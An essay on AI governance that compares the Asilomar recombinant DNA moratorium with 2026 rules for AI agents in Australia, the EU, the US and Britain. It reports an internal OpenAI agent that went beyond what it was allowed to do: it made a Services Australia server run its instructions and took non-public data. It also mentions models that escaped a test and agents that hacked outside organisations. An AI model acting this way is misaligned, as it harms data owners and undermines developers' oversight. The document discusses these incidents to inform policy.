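The best-known temporary ban in science was voluntary. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the experiments that worried the signatories most.

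In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They could not calculate the danger, so they ranked experiments by their best guess of the risk and matched each rank to a level of containment. Riskier experiments required more tightly sealed laboratories, and often bacteria weakened so that they would die outside the laboratory. The scientists recommended postponing a few experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976.

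Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at NIH then tested the main fear directly by putting DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria hardly ever caused an infection, although the virus itself infected mice easily. Other work suggested that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

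The rules made some research harder. In 1978 a Harvard team hoping to copy the human insulin gene flew to Porton Down, a British biological defence site, because the rules required a laboratory with the highest level of containment. The team copied the rat insulin gene by mistake. Its rival Genentech succeeded first by building the human gene from chemicals, a method the rules did not cover.

The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that competition and lobbying by scientists did much to loosen the rules, and that the evidence was narrower than NIH implied. Her point about the evidence is fair, since the best experiments concerned one weakened strain. Still, no known epidemic has come from the routine experiments for which NIH relaxed the rules.

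Asilomar worked largely because NIH could change its guidelines without a new law from Congress and could stop funding laboratories that ignored the guidelines. The field was also small and had few products to sell. Most important, researchers could work safely under the strict rules while they found out whether those rules were necessary.

Agents differ on nearly all of these points. Bacteria are useful in a sealed flask, but an agent can do little of the work people want from it without access to email, payments or the web. No agency pays for most of the research, so none can control it by withholding grants. Berg wrote in 2008 that such a meeting would be harder to repeat because so many scientists now work for companies. No one has an equivalent of the mouse experiment either, since a reassuring result for one model may not apply to the next.

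In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar appeal, calling for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Berg's group stopped its own experiments before holding the meeting, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had both released newer models by November.

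A parliament could still copy the design of the DNA rules by grading its requirements according to danger and letting a regulator relax them without new legislation. But somebody would have to pay for the experiments that show when relaxing them is safe.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that a minister later released to parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute, then turned to a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the website's server carry out its instructions,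 and retrieved both public and non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, the team emailed Services Australia at an address meant for security tips from the public, reporting no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the afternoon of 11 September. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

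OpenAI took 54 days to document the breach and another 29 to tell the agency. A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have removed most of the 29 days but none of the 54. To shorten the 54-day delay, a law would have to make developers monitor their agents while the agents work. The government was responsible for the last nine days, and a staffed contact point for AI incidents could have saved much of that time.

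The official inquiry by the prime minister's department (PM&C), *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but did not suit this kind of incident. It recommended, among other things, that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines.

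OpenAI apologised in September. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced plans for an AI safety regulator and legally binding standards for all companies that want to offer the most advanced AI in Australia. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), the standards would require companies to report incidents quickly, and it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. The government expects to legislate in 2027.

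Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 of the inquiry's recommendations. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm their models do. This would avoid the difficulty of proving that anyone at the company intended a break-in. But OpenAI searched its old records for incidents, and the offence could make companies reluctant to do the same. The law could reduce that danger by counting a prompt report in the company's favour, much as the American scheme does for pilots.

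Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor, so it gave a warning while doing fairly little harm. A reporting rule would be most useful if it collected reports of many more incidents like this one.

### The EU's AI Act

Much of European law on AI concerns products on the market, but the Medicare agent was not a product anyone could buy. The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents, so it regulates them mainly through its rules for the underlying model and for the job the agent does.

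Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, including the risk of losing control of the model, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office can also restrict or recall a model. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers began.

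Governments can also set further duties according to what an agent is used for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, such as harmful manipulation, and a longer set of high-risk uses, including some decisions about access to essential services. Agents that decide whether people qualify for public benefits would normally be high-risk. Their makers would have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, and a ministry would have to assess the effect on people's rights before using them.

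But these duties will not apply this winter. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline kept up to date by its research service, the 2026 amendments postponed most high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards were not ready. Legislators had, in effect, promised detailed safety requirements before anyone had worked them out. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards.

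Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. Supporters of stricter rules can make the same complaint, because agents will become entrenched during the delay.

In May 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report required by the Act's reporting duty. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what had changed since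 (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

Lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers a model that is still in testing. The Commission says developers' duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, concerned mainly with placing things on the market, and that there is no clear consensus on unreleased models. Both could be partly right. A developer may have to assess and report on a model throughout its life, while the power to recall the model has little effect if no customer has it. The EU could then demand an explanation of an incident like the Medicare breach but might struggle to prevent another one.

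### American states, Britain and the superintelligence bill

The United States has no comparable federal law, but three states have passed laws that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law allows 72 hours for reporting incidents, and AI Law Tracker gives its starting date as 1 January 2027.

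Illinois went further with a law that requires annual independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The states have continued to regulate AI despite President Trump's warning not to (Levy, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*), but Congress could still override them.

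California defines an incident narrowly, as loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The Medicare breach hurt nobody, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report it. A law that requires reports only of disasters will produce very little evidence, because disasters are rare and most of the information comes from near misses.

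Britain has no general AI law, and its AI Security Institute still depends on developers' cooperation. In October 2026 the government announced measures that included changes to legislation and a new system for responding to incidents, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026). That month, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

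*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in British law. These include the lack of mandatory incident reporting, a legal right of access to models, a power to stop dangerous activity, and controls on models that developers use internally. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, for which the case for strict early rules is strongest.

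The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. It would pause the development of advanced AI and outlaw both AI far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The magazine *Reason* argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the list of traits is broad enough to cover existing systems. The bill has not passed and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Casar has named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

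The bill comes close to the strong precautionary principle, and its sponsors can appeal to Gardiner's conditions. Nobody can reliably estimate the odds that people will permanently lose control of superintelligent AI, and that outcome would be unacceptable. But this argument supports a ban on superintelligence much better than a ban on every precursor. If the precursors include agents that already find software flaws and help with medical research, banning them would itself do substantial harm, which leaves the ban open to Sunstein's objection. The narrower version also needs a workable definition of what it bans, because AI already does a good deal of ordinary AI research.

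### Cost, concentration and firms moving abroad

Critics of early rules point out that compliance costs money, which large firms can afford more easily than small ones, and that some firms will move to places with laxer rules. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) summarises these concerns and adds the economist George Stigler's argument that regulation often ends up serving the companies it covers. A few firms with a lot at stake will lobby harder over the details than millions of people who each have little at stake.

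The objection about cost is strongest for licensing, because a year-long approval keeps the agent from customers for a year, and with today's tests the authority may not learn much in that time. Incident reporting would add little cost, since the developer already has most of the records. Requiring developers to monitor every agent would cost more, but OpenAI has shown that a large developer can search billions of runs.

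Market concentration is harder to avoid. The EU's data protection law led websites to drop small suppliers, and audits could favour large developers in the same way. California limits this by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This protects small firms, but it also spares a small firm that publishes the weights of a dangerous model from those duties. Basing the duties on a model's tested abilities would cover that firm, but more developers would have to pay for tests. Stigler's warning applies particularly to audits. Auditors have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them, so it would be better for the regulator to assign them.

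Moving its headquarters gives a company little protection from rules that apply to everyone who sells in a country. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, but the EU's AI Act covers them because they have customers in Europe. A company can still avoid such rules by withholding its products. Apple delayed several AI features in the EU in 2024, blaming European competition rules, and introduced many of them there the following spring. Few companies would give up a market as large as the EU for long. Australia has only about 28 million people, so a developer might decide that complying with unusual rules there was not worth the effort.

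A developer's leaving Australia would not protect Australians, however. The agent that broke into the Medicare website was not serving an Australian customer, and a developer with no business in the country could just as easily have run it. Australia would then have had to rely on a foreign government to learn of the breach, so countries have good reason to agree to share incident reports.
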